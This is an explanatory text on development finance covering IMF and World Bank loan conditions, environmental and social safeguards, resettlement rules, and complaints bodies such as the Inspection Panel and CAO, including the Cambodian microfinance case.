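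Dollar and Svensson found that successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions. This is compatible with the other study's findings because their evaluators judged whether the main reform had happened, and a government can achieve that while missing a dozen lesser conditions. Together, the two studies suggest that adding conditions gives lenders more breaches to forgive without producing more reform.

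Lenders have found it hard to shorten their lists of conditions. IMF staff told the Fund's evaluators that internal incentives rewarded toughness more than realism, and a former head of mission told Reinsberg and colleagues that a failed programme does little harm to staff's reputations. When officials do shorten a list, they may first drop the conditions the government likes best and leave the ones it resents. A designer can reduce some of these problems by giving one person the authority to refuse additions, and by asking each department that wants a new condition which existing one it would remove.

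Borrowers often sign long lists of conditions because they need the money and expect to be forgiven for missing some. One IMF programme with Indonesia contained 117 conditions. James Boughton, the Fund's historian, said later that "it was impossible, and everybody recognized it was impossible".

### Forestry conditions in Indonesia

Some of Indonesia's promises concerned its forests. The government had banned log exports in the 1980s and later replaced the ban with prohibitive export taxes. Domestic plywood mills could therefore buy logs cheaply and had little reason to use them carefully. Plywood exports were controlled by Apkindo, an association run by Bob Hasan, a close associate of President Suharto. Loggers paid levies into a Reforestation Fund, from which the government had lent money to an aircraft manufacturer.

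In January 1998, with the currency collapsing, Suharto signed a letter of intent in which the government promised to lower the log export tax in steps, eventually to 10 per cent, to end Apkindo's control of exports and to bring the Reforestation Fund into the state budget. It also promised to remove barriers to foreign investment in palm oil plantations, for which companies often clear forest. The World Bank attached forestry reforms to its own policy loans in the same period, and such loans were largely exempt from the environmental rules it applied to projects.

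The changes on paper came fairly quickly. The government cut the export taxes, Apkindo lost its formal powers, and the Reforestation Fund passed to the finance ministry. A 1999 Ernst & Young audit estimated that the fund had lost about $5.2 billion of public money over five years. Opening the fund's books was a real gain, and a Suharto government probably would not have allowed it without outside pressure.

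The forests fared worse. After Suharto resigned in May 1998, the central government lost much of its control over the provinces, and illegal logging spread even into national parks. Higher log prices encourage mills to waste less wood, but they also pay illegal loggers more, and the tax cut did nothing to improve policing. In October 2001 the government banned log exports again, partly because smugglers were using legal shipments as cover. When the IMF withheld money from Indonesia in late 2000, its main disputes with the government were about public finance and the central bank, not logging.

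The illegal logging began before the loan and grew in the disorder after Suharto's fall, so it would be unfair to blame the loan for it. But the loan's conditions mostly covered what a ministry in Jakarta could do by decree. Dollar and Svensson's model would have predicted failure for any reform programme that Suharto began in late 1997, because he was unelected, had ruled for over 30 years and governed an ethnically divided country. Yet the formal reforms mostly went through, partly under later governments. The lenders had no comparable influence over the district officials and police who decided whether a truck of stolen logs could pass.

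### Prior actions, outcomes and partial payment

Ghana's audit of its Covid spending showed the appeal of prior actions. They also seem to do better in IMF figures for 1987 to 1999, when borrowers carried them out in 80 per cent of programmes, compared with about 67 per cent for performance criteria and 57 per cent for structural benchmarks. But prior actions are usually the quicker steps, and according to Dreher's review for the IMF, the Fund often demanded minor ones as a sign of goodwill. The review also cites a study of programmes from 1992 to 1999 in which more prior actions did not improve implementation of the rest of the programme.

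A step makes a good prior action if it is important and hard to undo. In Indonesia, the audit of the Reforestation Fund would have qualified, because its findings could not be withdrawn once published. The cut in the log tax would have been a poor choice, since the government could reverse it by decree, and eventually banned log exports instead. For a reform that is easy to reverse, it makes more sense to spread the payments over several years and release each one only if the measure is still in force.

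As the river example showed, a government can be punished for bad luck if the loan depends on an outcome, while a law alone may change little. When the IMF prescribed measures instead of targets, the borrower was safer from bad luck but had less room to adapt if the measures did not work. There is usually some change in practice, between the law and the final outcome, that the government controls and an outsider can check. For Indonesia's forests, this might have been the share of logs arriving at large mills with valid papers, checked by unannounced visits.

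The lender must also decide how much to withhold for each breach. If a single missed condition stops the whole loan, the penalty will often look excessive and the board will grant a waiver. The IMF's Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which opened in 2022, offers 20-year loans to help countries deal with long-term threats such as climate change. It instead ties each payment to a particular reform, so a government that misses one does not receive that payment until it catches up, but can still draw the rest. Some of the reforms, such as fuel taxes, are politically difficult, while many are procedural, such as guidelines for weighing flood risk in public investment.

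Splitting the money this way makes it easier to refuse a payment, but it also lets a government pick only the easy reforms. Suppose a lender offers $300 million for six measures, at $50 million each. Five are guidelines that the government can issue with almost no expense or opposition, and the sixth is a fuel tax that would lose it political support it values at $80 million. The government will issue the guidelines, collect $250 million and skip the tax. If the lender instead offered $150 million for the tax and $30 million for each guideline, the total would stay the same and the tax would be worth passing.

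The facility is still all-or-nothing in one respect, because a country can use it only alongside a regular IMF programme. A dispute over the budget deficit can therefore hold up the climate money too. This rule protects the IMF from lending for flood defences to a government that is about to default, but a ministry that has met its conditions may go unpaid because another ministry has not.

Conditions can also change with the lender's politics. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, complained that the IMF spent too much time on climate change. The IMF has also opened a new review of its programme design and conditionality, after its 2018 review found that programmes had often assumed too much growth and that structural conditions were increasing again. A government that needs ten years to rebuild its coastal defences has reason to doubt that the lender will still care about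 them when the later payments are due. The lender can reduce that doubt by committing the money and setting the payment terms at the start.

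## Screening and supervising projects under World Bank safeguards

When the World Bank finances a particular dam or road, it has more leverage over the borrower than it had over Indonesia on forests. It can inspect the site before it lends, set rules for the project and send staff to check whether the government follows them. These rules are called safeguards, and the Bank strengthened them after a dispute over a dam in western India.

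### The Narmada dispute

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam and its canals, on the Narmada river. At least 100,000 people lived on land that the reservoir would flood. The Bank already had a resettlement policy, but it approved the money before India had a full plan for moving the residents. After years of protest in the valley and abroad, the Bank commissioned an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme.

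Morse's team reported in 1992 that neither the Bank nor India had properly assessed the effects on people or the environment. It judged that India could not adequately resettle everyone under the circumstances at the time, and advised the Bank to step back. The Bank instead gave India about six months to meet targets. In March 1993, just before the deadline, India gave up the rest of the money, and later finished the dam without the Bank.

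The review exposed a failure of enforcement more than a lack of rules. According to *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010), a study by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, the policies behind the safeguards dated from the 1980s but gained prominence only after Morse's report. The Bank then created the Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints, and in 1999 added an internal unit to check the quality of its safeguards work.

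### One project under the current framework

The Bank replaced most of the old policies with its Environmental and Social Framework, which it adopted in 2016 and applies to projects begun since October 2018. The framework contains ten standards for borrowers and a separate policy for the Bank. Suppose a government wants to borrow $300 million for an irrigation reservoir that would flood the homes of 2,000 people, the fields of another 3,000 and part of a forest. The table lists the ten standards, with an example of what each might involve. Their names are slightly shortened from those in the Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2024).

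| Standard | What it might involve at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| 1. Assessing and managing risks | Comparing possible sites before choosing one |
| 2. Labour and working conditions | Contracts and safety equipment for builders |
| 3. Resource efficiency and pollution | Keeping fuel and cement out of the river |
| 4. Community health and safety | An expert review of the dam's design |
| 5. Land acquisition and involuntary resettlement | Compensating and rehousing people who lose homes or fields |
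| 6. Biodiversity and living natural resources | Moving the waterline to spare the forest |
| 7. Indigenous peoples and similar traditional communities | Seeking a forest community's consent before moving it |
| 8. Cultural heritage | Relocating a graveyard with the families' agreement |
| 9. Financial intermediaries | Nothing, unless a local bank passes on the loan |
| 10. Stakeholder engagement and disclosure | Publishing the plans and answering complaints |

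Bank staff first rate the project's risk as high, substantial, moderate or low. The reservoir would almost certainly be high-risk. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026) requires a manager of the Bank's environmental and social specialists to clear every project's initial rating. That manager also clears the later plans for high-risk and substantial-risk projects, while the specialist on the project team can clear them alone for the rest. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer a low rating, because it means less review by people outside the team.

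The government, not the Bank, then assesses the likely harm. It should first look for ways to avoid the harm, such as building a lower dam, then ways to reduce it, and only then ways to compensate for it. Bank staff check whether the project can meet the standards and whether the responsible ministry has the people to manage it. Where the ministry is weak, Bank staff may also help carry out the assessment. This probably improves the assessment, but it means the Bank partly reviews its own work.

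The government's promises go into an environmental and social commitment plan, which lists each measure with a completion date and forms part of the loan agreement. A commitment such as "Do not close the dam's gates until every household below the waterline has moved" is much easier to enforce than "support affected communities". The plan also lets the government finish certain documents after the board has approved the loan. This is sensible if engineers have not yet fixed the route of a canal, but the Bank gives up some of the leverage of a prior action.

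For a risky project, the government has to publish the main documents before the Bank completes its appraisal. This gives villagers a chance to object while engineers can still change the design. Once the board approves the loan, a specialist on the Bank's team monitors the work, advises the government and rates the project's environmental and social performance in regular reports. If new problems appear, staff can raise the risk rating, which brings in more senior oversight.

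If the government breaks its commitments, the Bank can suspend payments and eventually cancel the loan. In December 2015 it cancelled its funding for a road project in Uganda after allegations that construction workers had sexually abused local girls. The Bank Information Center, an advocacy group, thinks the World Bank is more willing to suspend payments than the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies. The group gives no rate of suspension, so its opinion doesn't show how often the Bank pays governments that have not complied.

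Suspending payments works best early in a project. If the Bank stops the money before the dam is built, the villagers stay where they are. Once the water is rising, suspension may leave 2,000 people in half-built houses, and the Bank faces the Samaritan's dilemma again. It can reduce this problem by tying payments for the upper part of the dam wall to completed resettlement, so that construction stops before the fields flood if resettlement is late.

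### How resettlement should work

Standard 5 applies when a project takes land, or restricts its use, and the people living there cannot refuse. It covers physical displacement, where people lose their homes, and economic displacement, where they lose fields, fishing grounds or other sources of income. The government must first try to avoid both. For example, building a reservoir's dam five metres lower might save a whole village and store only slightly less water.

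The borrower then takes a census of the affected people and sets a cut-off date. Anyone who moves in after that date is not eligible for compensation, which discourages people from putting up huts to claim it. People with legal title to their land, or with a claim that national law can recognise, receive compensation for the land. People with neither are not paid for the land, but they receive compensation for their houses and crops, and help with resettling. Many national laws give this group little or nothing.

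The government must pay replacement cost. If a family's old house would sell for $3,000 but an equivalent new one costs $8,000 to build, the family should get $8,000 plus any fees and taxes, with no deduction for the age of the old house. The government should offer farmers replacement land where possible, because a family that receives only cash may spend it and have no income afterwards. The government may take the land only after it has paid, apart from limited exceptions such as a disputed payment held in a special account.

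The standard also requires the government to help people restore their incomes at least to their previous level. A supervisor can check a payment against a bank record in an afternoon, but needs a survey several years later to find out whether a farmer earns as much as before. By then the lender may have paid out the whole loan, but it can plan to hold back part of the money until after the survey.

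In the 2010 evaluation's sample of projects from a ten-year period, involuntary resettlement affected about 418,000 people, 41 per cent of whom had to move home. The evaluators estimated that new projects across the Bank affected a further 166,500 people a year, and that active projects were affecting over 1 million people at any one time.

### What the Bank's evaluators found

The Independent Evaluation Group examined projects approved in fiscal years 1999 to 2008, under the old safeguards. Those rules put projects with the most serious risks in Category A, those with more manageable risks in B and those with little or no risk in C. The evaluators concluded that the safeguards had helped avoid or reduce large-scale harm. Three-quarters of the non-governmental organisations that answered their survey thought the World Bank Group was doing better than in the 1990s, and 10 per cent thought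 it was doing worse.

The Bank prepared projects much better than it supervised them. Preparation was satisfactory in 85 per cent of cases, and over 90 per cent of the projects reviewed had satisfactory assessments and plans. But more than a third of projects had inadequate environmental and social supervision, mostly because of unrealistic ratings and poor or missing monitoring. The Bank supervised its riskiest projects, those in Category A, more closely, and four-fifths of them had adequate supervision. The record was worst in Sub-Saharan Africa and best in East Asia and the Pacific. The evaluators blamed staff incentives and unpredictable budgets. Like the officials in Svensson's account, Bank staff had stronger reasons to get a loan approved than to follow it up.

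Evidence of results was harder to find. Completion reports did not cover safeguard performance for a fifth of Category A projects and half of Category B projects. The evaluators could confirm that borrowers had reduced the expected harm in only two-thirds of their sample. The remaining third did not necessarily do damage, since some projects may have gone well but kept poor records, but the missing evidence weakens the favourable overall verdict. The evaluators also estimated the benefits of safeguards largely from the risks identified beforehand, some of which might not have caused harm.

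The current framework was partly a response to these findings. It covers labour conditions and community safety, which the old rules largely left out, and puts more emphasis on what happens after approval. By July 2024 it applied to 1,546 projects, of which 593 had been running for more than three years. The Independent Evaluation Group began a full evaluation that year, but first had to turn the Bank's records into a usable database. The Group also noted that the Bank had made less progress on adding environmental and social outcomes to the results that projects must measure.

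The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* scheduled the evaluation for the year ending in June 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The results are meant to help the World Bank Group move to a single framework for its public and private lending, and the Bank has issued its current procedures on an interim basis. For now, the best broad evidence on supervision comes from projects that the Bank approved under the old rules.

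### What satellites show about forests

Satellite images avoid the problem of missing reports. *The Local Impacts of World Bank Development Projects Near Sites of Conservation* (Buchanan, Parks and colleagues, 2018) used them to measure tree loss in places important for birds and other wildlife. The project locations came from AidData, a research group that maps development projects, and two of its members worked on the study.

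The researchers compared sites within 10 kilometres of a Bank project with sites more than 100 kilometres from any known one. The satellite analysis covered projects approved between 2006 and 2010 and tree loss from 2006 to 2012. The researchers paired each site near a project with a distant one that had similar terrain, population density, farmland, roads, legal protection and earlier tree loss. Without this matching, Bank projects might appear to cause deforestation merely because the Bank builds roads where people are already clearing forest.

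The two groups lost trees at similar rates. Observers on the ground scored the condition of each site and the threats to it, and their reports also showed no significant difference. Category A projects had no detectable net effect on tree loss, while sites near Category B projects lost trees more slowly than the sites they were matched with.

This is encouraging, because 89 per cent of the Bank projects near these sites were in Category A or B and therefore had the stricter safeguards. But the comparison is with sites that had no known Bank project nearby. Isolating the effect of the safeguards would require comparing similar projects with and without them. The Bank also spent unusually large amounts on environmental measures in projects near these sites, so the result may not hold for its other projects.

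The study could also miss local damage. If a road clears 2 square kilometres of a 200-square-kilometre reserve, the reserve loses only 1% of its area, which may be hard to distinguish from normal variation between sites. Some projects had been running for only two years when the images ended, too soon for settlers to have followed a new road into the forest. Buchanan and colleagues accept that their method may have missed small effects, good or bad.

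### Delay and the choice of projects

Safeguards can also change which projects a bank finances at all, which neither supervision records nor images of project sites would show. In *Giving Aid Effectively* (2016), the political scientist Mark Buntaine argues that development banks are under pressure to approve loans, so their staff avoid repeating in a country the kinds of project that have brought delay and public scrutiny there. In an earlier study, Buntaine found that the Asian Development Bank considered a borrower's environmental record when allocating money for environmentally risky projects.

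This is a form of selectivity, and it suggests a penalty that studies of payments within a single programme, such as Svensson's, would miss. A government that breaks its resettlement promises may receive all the money for one dam and then struggle to finance the next. The threat works only if the government wants another risky project and the lender considers its record on the last one. The findings are observational, and a government with a bad record may instead have stopped proposing dams.

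Many borrowers and some Bank staff see the same delay as a fault. Officials who avoid projects that take two extra years to approve may reject a useful irrigation scheme along with a harmful one. The villagers who never get the water are unlikely to protest to the Bank, so the loss attracts little attention.

The direct expense of safeguards is modest. The 2010 evaluation estimated that borrowers spent about 3 per cent of a project's total cost on them, or 5 per cent of what the Bank lent. Delay can easily cost more. Suppose a road costs $100 million and its benefits are worth $150 million, a gain of $50 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a year's delay reduces that gain by about $4.5 million, to $45.5 million, while the safeguards cost $3 million.

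It is less clear how many good projects safeguards prevent. The Bank's lending for infrastructure and agriculture fell sharply in the 1990s, when it was tightening its rules, which fits the complaint that safeguards block good projects. But this lending started growing again after 2003 while the safeguards were still in force, so they cannot have made it impossible. The Bank has been trying to speed up its procedures since June 2023. It could save time at little risk by shortening the review of a school roof, but cutting the months spent finding out who lives on land that a reservoir would flood would remove much of the protection.

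### How the rules lose force in use

Critics describe several ways in which strict written rules can have little effect. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Over the ten years covered by the 2010 evaluation, the Bank rated a growing share of its projects as higher risk, although one complaint is that staff rate risks too low. Category A grew from 5 to 11 per cent of projects and Category B from 37 to 51 per cent, while Category C shrank from 40 to 18 per cent. More infrastructure lending explains some of this shift, but the evaluators also saw it as a sign of greater caution. Their main criticism was that Category B had become too broad, covering both serious and minor risks. The four current classes should help. The evaluators found clearer underrating at IFC and the World Bank Group's insurance arm, where several Category B projects would have been in Category A under the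 Bank's own system.

Critics also say that consultants copy plans from one project to the next and that borrowers then ignore them. The high marks for planning documents give little support to the first criticism, though a reviewer in Washington can find a copied plan satisfactory. The second has better support, because other studies by the same evaluators found poor follow-up even where an assessment had identified serious risks to nearby wildlife. A newer evaluation, summarised in the Independent Evaluation Group's work programme, found a similar problem with biodiversity offsets, in which a developer protects or restores habitat in one place to make up for destroying it in another. Borrowers increasingly use offsets but often carry them out inconsistently.

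Most of the violations that the Inspection Panel found began with design problems, such as inadequate assessment or consultation. About a fifth came from neglect during implementation, but this does not show that borrowers usually carry out their plans, because the Panel reviews only projects that people complain about.

The current framework allows a project to follow the borrower's own laws and institutions where they would achieve much the same result as the Bank's standards, so reliance on weak national systems is a growing concern. If this approach works, better national rules can also protect people from projects the Bank does not finance, which its safeguards do not cover. In Kenya, a World Bank assessment found fairly strong laws but gaps in putting them into practice. KBC's *Kenya seeks stronger environmental and social safeguards as development expands* reports that the law provides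 compensation for land, but that help with rebuilding livelihoods needs strengthening. A Bank specialist told the broadcaster that the Bank would not fully rely on the government in some areas.

The Bank does not seem to be handing over responsibility blindly, at least in Kenya. But in the 2010 evaluation, projects performed worse when the Bank delegated oversight to the units running them, or accepted a general policy framework in place of a specific risk assessment. Both arrangements depended on later follow-up, which often did not happen.

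Policy loans are a more obvious gap because the ten standards don't cover them. Indonesia's forestry conditions show how much environmental harm a change in policy might do. Under a separate rule, Bank staff are supposed to consider whether the reforms in a policy loan are likely to have significant effects on the environment or the poor. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Managing Environmental and Social Risks in Development Policy Financing* (2015) assessed how they applied it. Staff had identified environmental and social risks just over half as often as the evaluators' experts, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's risk rating record for policy lending slammed by internal evaluator* (2016). The experts may have been too cautious, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

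Policy loans are exempt from the Bank's safeguards, which is a proven gap in protection, but no one has shown that the Bank uses these loans to evade the safeguards. By 2010, policy loans, sector-wide programmes and lending through local banks made up more than half of its portfolio, but governments had other reasons to want budget money, including the financial crisis. A good test would be whether policy lending grows fastest in countries where safeguards have just delayed a large project.

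Finally, a government can borrow from someone else or use its own money, as India did at Sardar Sarovar. Competition can also lead lenders to ease their terms. Diego Hernandez's *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans in African countries that received more Chinese aid. Those were policy conditions rather than safeguards, and the countries may have differed in other ways, but a government that dislikes resettlement rules has the same bargaining power.

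Borrowing elsewhere is expensive where the alternative is a commercial loan at a much higher interest rate, so the poorest countries are the least free to do it. Lenders can further reduce the incentive to switch by adopting similar rules. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development based its standards on IFC's in 2008, and private banks had already used IFC's safeguards as the model for the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for financing large projects. By October 2009, 67 financial institutions had adopted the code, but a government could still borrow from a lender that had not.

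## Complaints bodies and holding the lender to its own rules

Most of the people who check a World Bank project work for the Bank, which wants to finance it. If they report that a government has broken its resettlement promises, they embarrass the ministry, the manager who approved the loan and colleagues who hope to lend to the same country again. Such a system is open to capture, meaning that the parties it was meant to restrain can come to control it or its checks. Those parties include the lender, because the safeguards bind its staff as well as the borrower.

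Villagers whose fields have flooded do not share this conflict of interest, and they know whether the compensation arrived. But they have no contract with the Bank, and its legal immunity makes it hard to sue. A complaints body lets them start an investigation that Bank staff would not start.

The World Bank set up the Inspection Panel, the first such body at a development bank, in 1993, after the Narmada dispute. Its three members examine the Bank's lending to governments. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) examines IFC, which lends to companies, and the World Bank Group's insurance arm. Both report to the boards of directors, who represent the governments that own the institutions, rather than to management.

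### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose the government building the irrigation reservoir pays families $3,000 for houses that cost $8,000 to replace, and Bank staff do not object. Before the families can complain, they have to find out that the Panel exists. The Bank does not require borrowers to tell them, and they may not know that the Bank is paying for the dam. A non-governmental organisation often helps people in this position to complain.

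The Panel then decides whether it can accept the complaint. The families must already have raised the problem with the Bank and given it a chance to respond. If the Panel recommends an investigation and the board agrees, the investigators ask whether the Bank followed its own rules and whether any failure contributed to the harm. They do not judge the government, so they might find that Bank staff should have noticed the missing $5,000, but they could not find that the ministry broke the law by keeping it.

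After a finding of non-compliance, management proposes an action plan and the board votes on it. The plan might include a second payment to the families, but neither the Panel nor CAO can order one, though CAO has more freedom at other stages. The table draws on the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which outside experts wrote for the boards.

| Stage | Inspection Panel | CAO |
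|---|---|---|
| Accepting a complaint | Complex, restrictive criteria | Simple criteria |
| Mediation | A separate service, open only if the Panel recommends an investigation | Available before any investigation, if both sides agree |
| Approving an investigation | The board decides | CAO decides, but management can ask the board to review the decision |
| Recommending remedies | Not allowed | Allowed |
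| Checking the action plan | Only under certain conditions | CAO monitors it |

The Panel defends its strict rules for accepting complaints by arguing that it is a last resort, and it fears that looser rules would bring it many cases that the Bank's ordinary grievance service now handles. The Task Force disagreed, noting that most comparable development banks no longer treat their complaints bodies as a last resort.

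By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is fewer than six a year, although many thousands of people have lost their homes or land to the Bank's projects. The low number is more likely due to barriers to complaining than to the Bank rarely breaking its rules. For the size of the Bank's portfolio, the Panel handles few cases compared with similar bodies elsewhere.

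A count of complaints also doesn't show how many led to an investigation, a finding against the Bank and then a remedy. The Task Force judged that "numerous" findings by both bodies had led to action, which is encouraging but doesn't give a success rate. Remedies can also take a long time. CAO accepted one complaint from Jordan in March 2020, and IFC was still carrying out the action plan six years later.

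The figures for mediation are better. In a survey covering 23 CAO cases between 2017 and 2024, companies and local complainants both rated the process and its results about 7 or 8 out of 10. Non-governmental organisations that had brought complaints rated them 5 to 7. But both sides had agreed to mediate, so these cases were probably easier to settle than those that went to an investigation.

### The Cambodian microfinance case

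Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. In Cambodia the average loan rose from $409 in 2006, or 67 per cent of annual output per person, to $4,578 in 2023, or 188 per cent. Most borrowers who offer security pledge their land. IFC has invested more than $400 million in the country's microfinance lenders over ten years, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

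In February 2022 two Cambodian groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to CAO on behalf of 19 borrowers from six lenders. One borrower later dropped out. IFC had made 13 investments in the lenders, directly in three of them and through investment funds and a holding company in the other three.

The case moved slowly, according to CAO's *Cambodia*, its public record. CAO accepted the complaint in April 2022, but the parties could not agree to mediate. In June 2023 CAO decided to investigate because it had found early signs of harm and of IFC breaking its rules, and a plausible link between the two. IFC's management asked the board to review that decision but withdrew the request a month later. CAO sent its findings to the board in October 2025, and the board acted on them the following June, more than four years after the complaint.

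CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) describes what the 18 borrowers said had happened to them. Fifteen had lost income after selling land or other assets to repay their debts. Ten had taken children out of school, and all those children had gone to work. Six households had cut back on food. All but one borrower reported threats from loan officers, such as threats to call the police or seize their homes. Seven were Indigenous people who had sold plots overlapping their communal land.

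IFC's management accepted that these harms were serious but disputed their causes. In its *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026), it pointed out that all 18 borrowers had also borrowed elsewhere, and that drought, illness and the pandemic had made repayment harder. No lender had seized any land or taken any of the borrowers to court. Five of the seven Indigenous borrowers had sold land to members of their own community. The lenders could not check individual accounts because the borrowers, fearing reprisals, had asked CAO to keep their names confidential.

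These are fair objections to blaming any single loan, but they do less to answer CAO's criticism of IFC's procedures. IFC had rated all 13 investments as low or medium risk without considering what debt might do to poor borrowers. It accepted the lenders' assurances that Indigenous land was not at risk, and it confirmed that they had complaint channels without checking whether the channels worked.

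IFC replied that it protected borrowers through a separate process, based on a voluntary industry code called the Client Protection Principles. It said its staff sampled loan files before investing and visited lenders every year afterwards. CAO had found that staff rarely interviewed borrowers and did not monitor compliance with the code once IFC had invested. IFC's management conceded that its monitoring needed strengthening.

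### What the rules covered

The central dispute was whether IFC's environmental and social rules protected borrowers at all. A footnote in its 2012 policy defines social impacts as those on the "surrounding community and workers" of the business activity that IFC supports. Management argued that the supported activity was whatever the borrower did with the money. On that reading, if a farmer borrows to plant cassava, the rules cover the field's effect on the neighbours, and the Client Protection Principles cover how the lender collects the debt.

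CAO read the same policy more broadly. It argued that the rules cover all the social risks of an investment unless they specifically exclude one, and that no clause excludes borrowers. The policy also commits IFC to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on the poor or vulnerable. IFC's list of activities it will not finance includes a microfinance entry that rules out activities encroaching on Indigenous land without the community's documented consent. Management answered that this entry applied to the business a loan paid for, not to an Indigenous borrower's own decision to pledge or sell land.

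The board sided with management. On 24 June 2026, IFC (2026) announced that there had been "no policy noncompliance". The board still approved help for the 18 complainants under a "Special Management Action Plan", which CAO would monitor. A local facilitator would help the complainants seek easier repayment terms and use Cambodia's existing complaints services. IFC would also help create a financial ombudsman and improve certification for about 65,000 loan officers.

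The next day CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned. Her *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026) gives no detailed reasons, but describes her decision as coming "in the wake of" the board's. On 6 July CAO (2026) reported that the board had told it to suspend its other cases on the protection of microfinance borrowers and to accept no new ones while the policy was under discussion. The notice lists nine related cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. CAO was to ask 11 other Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help as the 18 without an investigation.

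### A dispute about scope or an overruled check

There is a good case that this was a genuine disagreement about the rules. Management had held the same position since November 2022, long before CAO reached its findings, and the policy's footnote fits management's reading better than CAO's. Management also noted that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank had recently clarified that their environmental and social rules cover consumers only in matters of product safety, although the European Investment Bank takes a broader view. CAO's mandate is to judge whether IFC followed its rules, not whether the rules are good enough. If CAO could extend the rules later, IFC would be answerable for duties nobody had known about when it invested.

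The board still accepts findings in other cases. On 10 July 2026, CAO announced that the board had approved an ordinary action plan after an investigation of IFC's investment in the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan.

Critics say the lender's owners overruled their own complaints body. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls the decision unprecedented and argues that it freed management from any duty to plan how to repair the harm. The special plan partly answers this criticism, but management had maintained in February that it was not presenting an action plan, and the board approved the special plan only "on an exceptional basis". Human Rights Watch objects that the plan lacks compensation, debt relief and the return of land, and relies on complaints services that both the group and CAO had found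 ineffective.

The suspension of the other cases is harder to defend than the ruling on scope. Arna Hartmann, an expert on accountability at development banks, called the suspension "unheard of" in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, published by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. ICIJ also describes an earlier clash over Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Africa. A law firm found that IFC had not intended to obstruct CAO but could have cooperated faster and more rigorously. According to ICIJ, the board had also held back a critical report on a rubber company in Liberia for over a year.

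Money may partly explain why scope mattered so much. Cancelling an average-sized loan for each of the 18 complainants would cost about $82,000, while doing the same for all 1.47 million microfinance borrowers in Cambodia would cost about $6.7 billion. IFC financed only part of that market, and CAO did not propose cancelling everyone's debt, but it did recommend a programme for individual borrowers beyond the 18. CAO could also have applied the same reading of the rules to IFC's microfinance investments in other countries.

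Both readings are partly right. The wording on customers was open to honest dispute, but the entry on Indigenous land explicitly mentions microfinance and deserved a separate answer. In its statement, the board rejected all the findings together and did not explain how it interpreted the policy. It also acted too late, because it could have settled the question when management first raised it in July 2023, before the borrowers spent two more years helping with an investigation.

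### Merging the complaints bodies

Two weeks before the Cambodian decision, the boards agreed to combine the Inspection Panel, the Bank's mediation service and CAO. The World Bank (2026) announced that the new body would report directly to the boards and that its policy would be guided by "non-regression", meaning that existing protections should not be weakened. A single place to complain could help people who do not know which part of the World Bank Group is financing a project.

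The promise is hard to judge because the two main bodies have different rules. A merged body that needed board approval for every investigation would preserve the Panel's position but weaken CAO's. To avoid weakening anyone's protection, the boards would have to keep two sets of procedures or give people affected by government projects the stronger rights now available only against IFC. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), by a campaigner at the environmental group Urgewald, complains that the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new policy.

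Keeping the complaints procedure at least as strong as it is now would not protect complainants if IFC's rules became narrower. IFC is revising its sustainability rules, and the board has left the treatment of microfinance borrowers to that revision. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) points out that the revised rules will determine what the new body can examine. Narrower rules could prevent it from taking a case like the Cambodian one, however good its investigators are.

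Mutual reliance agreements raise a similar problem. They let two development banks that finance the same project apply only one bank's environmental and social standards. The borrower prepares one assessment instead of two, which saves time and avoids contradictory instructions. The World Bank Group has such an agreement with the Asian Development Bank.

According to TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion article by two advocates for affected communities, these agreements also restrict people to the complaints body of the bank whose rules apply. If that body has stricter entry rules or cannot recommend a remedy, the villagers lose protection under an agreement they had no part in. Banks can share standards without restricting people to one complaints body. In a dispute over the Nachtigal hydropower project in Cameroon, CAO mediated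 jointly with the World Bank's mediation service and the African Development Bank's complaints body.

The same article reports that the board approved a hydropower project in Bhutan in early 2026 and waived affected people's access to CAO, although both the World Bank and IFC were financing it. Those people can presumably still turn to the Inspection Panel, because the Bank is one of the lenders. But the Panel cannot recommend remedies and needs the board's approval to investigate.

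### Pressure from the owners

Complaints bodies that report to the board have some protection from management but little from the governments the directors represent. Those governments can change the Bank's priorities. On 29 June 2026, after pressure from the United States, the Bank retired its goal of devoting 45 per cent of annual lending to projects with climate benefits. The Straits Times' *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45 pct of lending resources* reports that France and 18 other countries had backed the Bank's climate work in a letter the previous October. The goal was a target for the Bank's own lending, not a condition on borrowers, so dropping it did not relax any safeguard. But a shareholder this influential could also press for narrower safeguards or a more cautious head of the complaints body.

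### Choices for a new complaints body

Danny Bradlow, a professor at the University of Pretoria, told the Bretton Woods Project that the investigators can be independent only if the board appoints them, they report only to the board and management has no say in their work. Those conditions protect them from management, but would not have helped CAO in June 2026, when the board itself rejected the findings. CAO's policy requires civil society representatives on the committee that selects its head, and more than 50 organisations asked for the same at the merged body. The boards appointed the merged body's first head, Woochong Um, in November 2026. A single fixed term would also help, because a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the directors.

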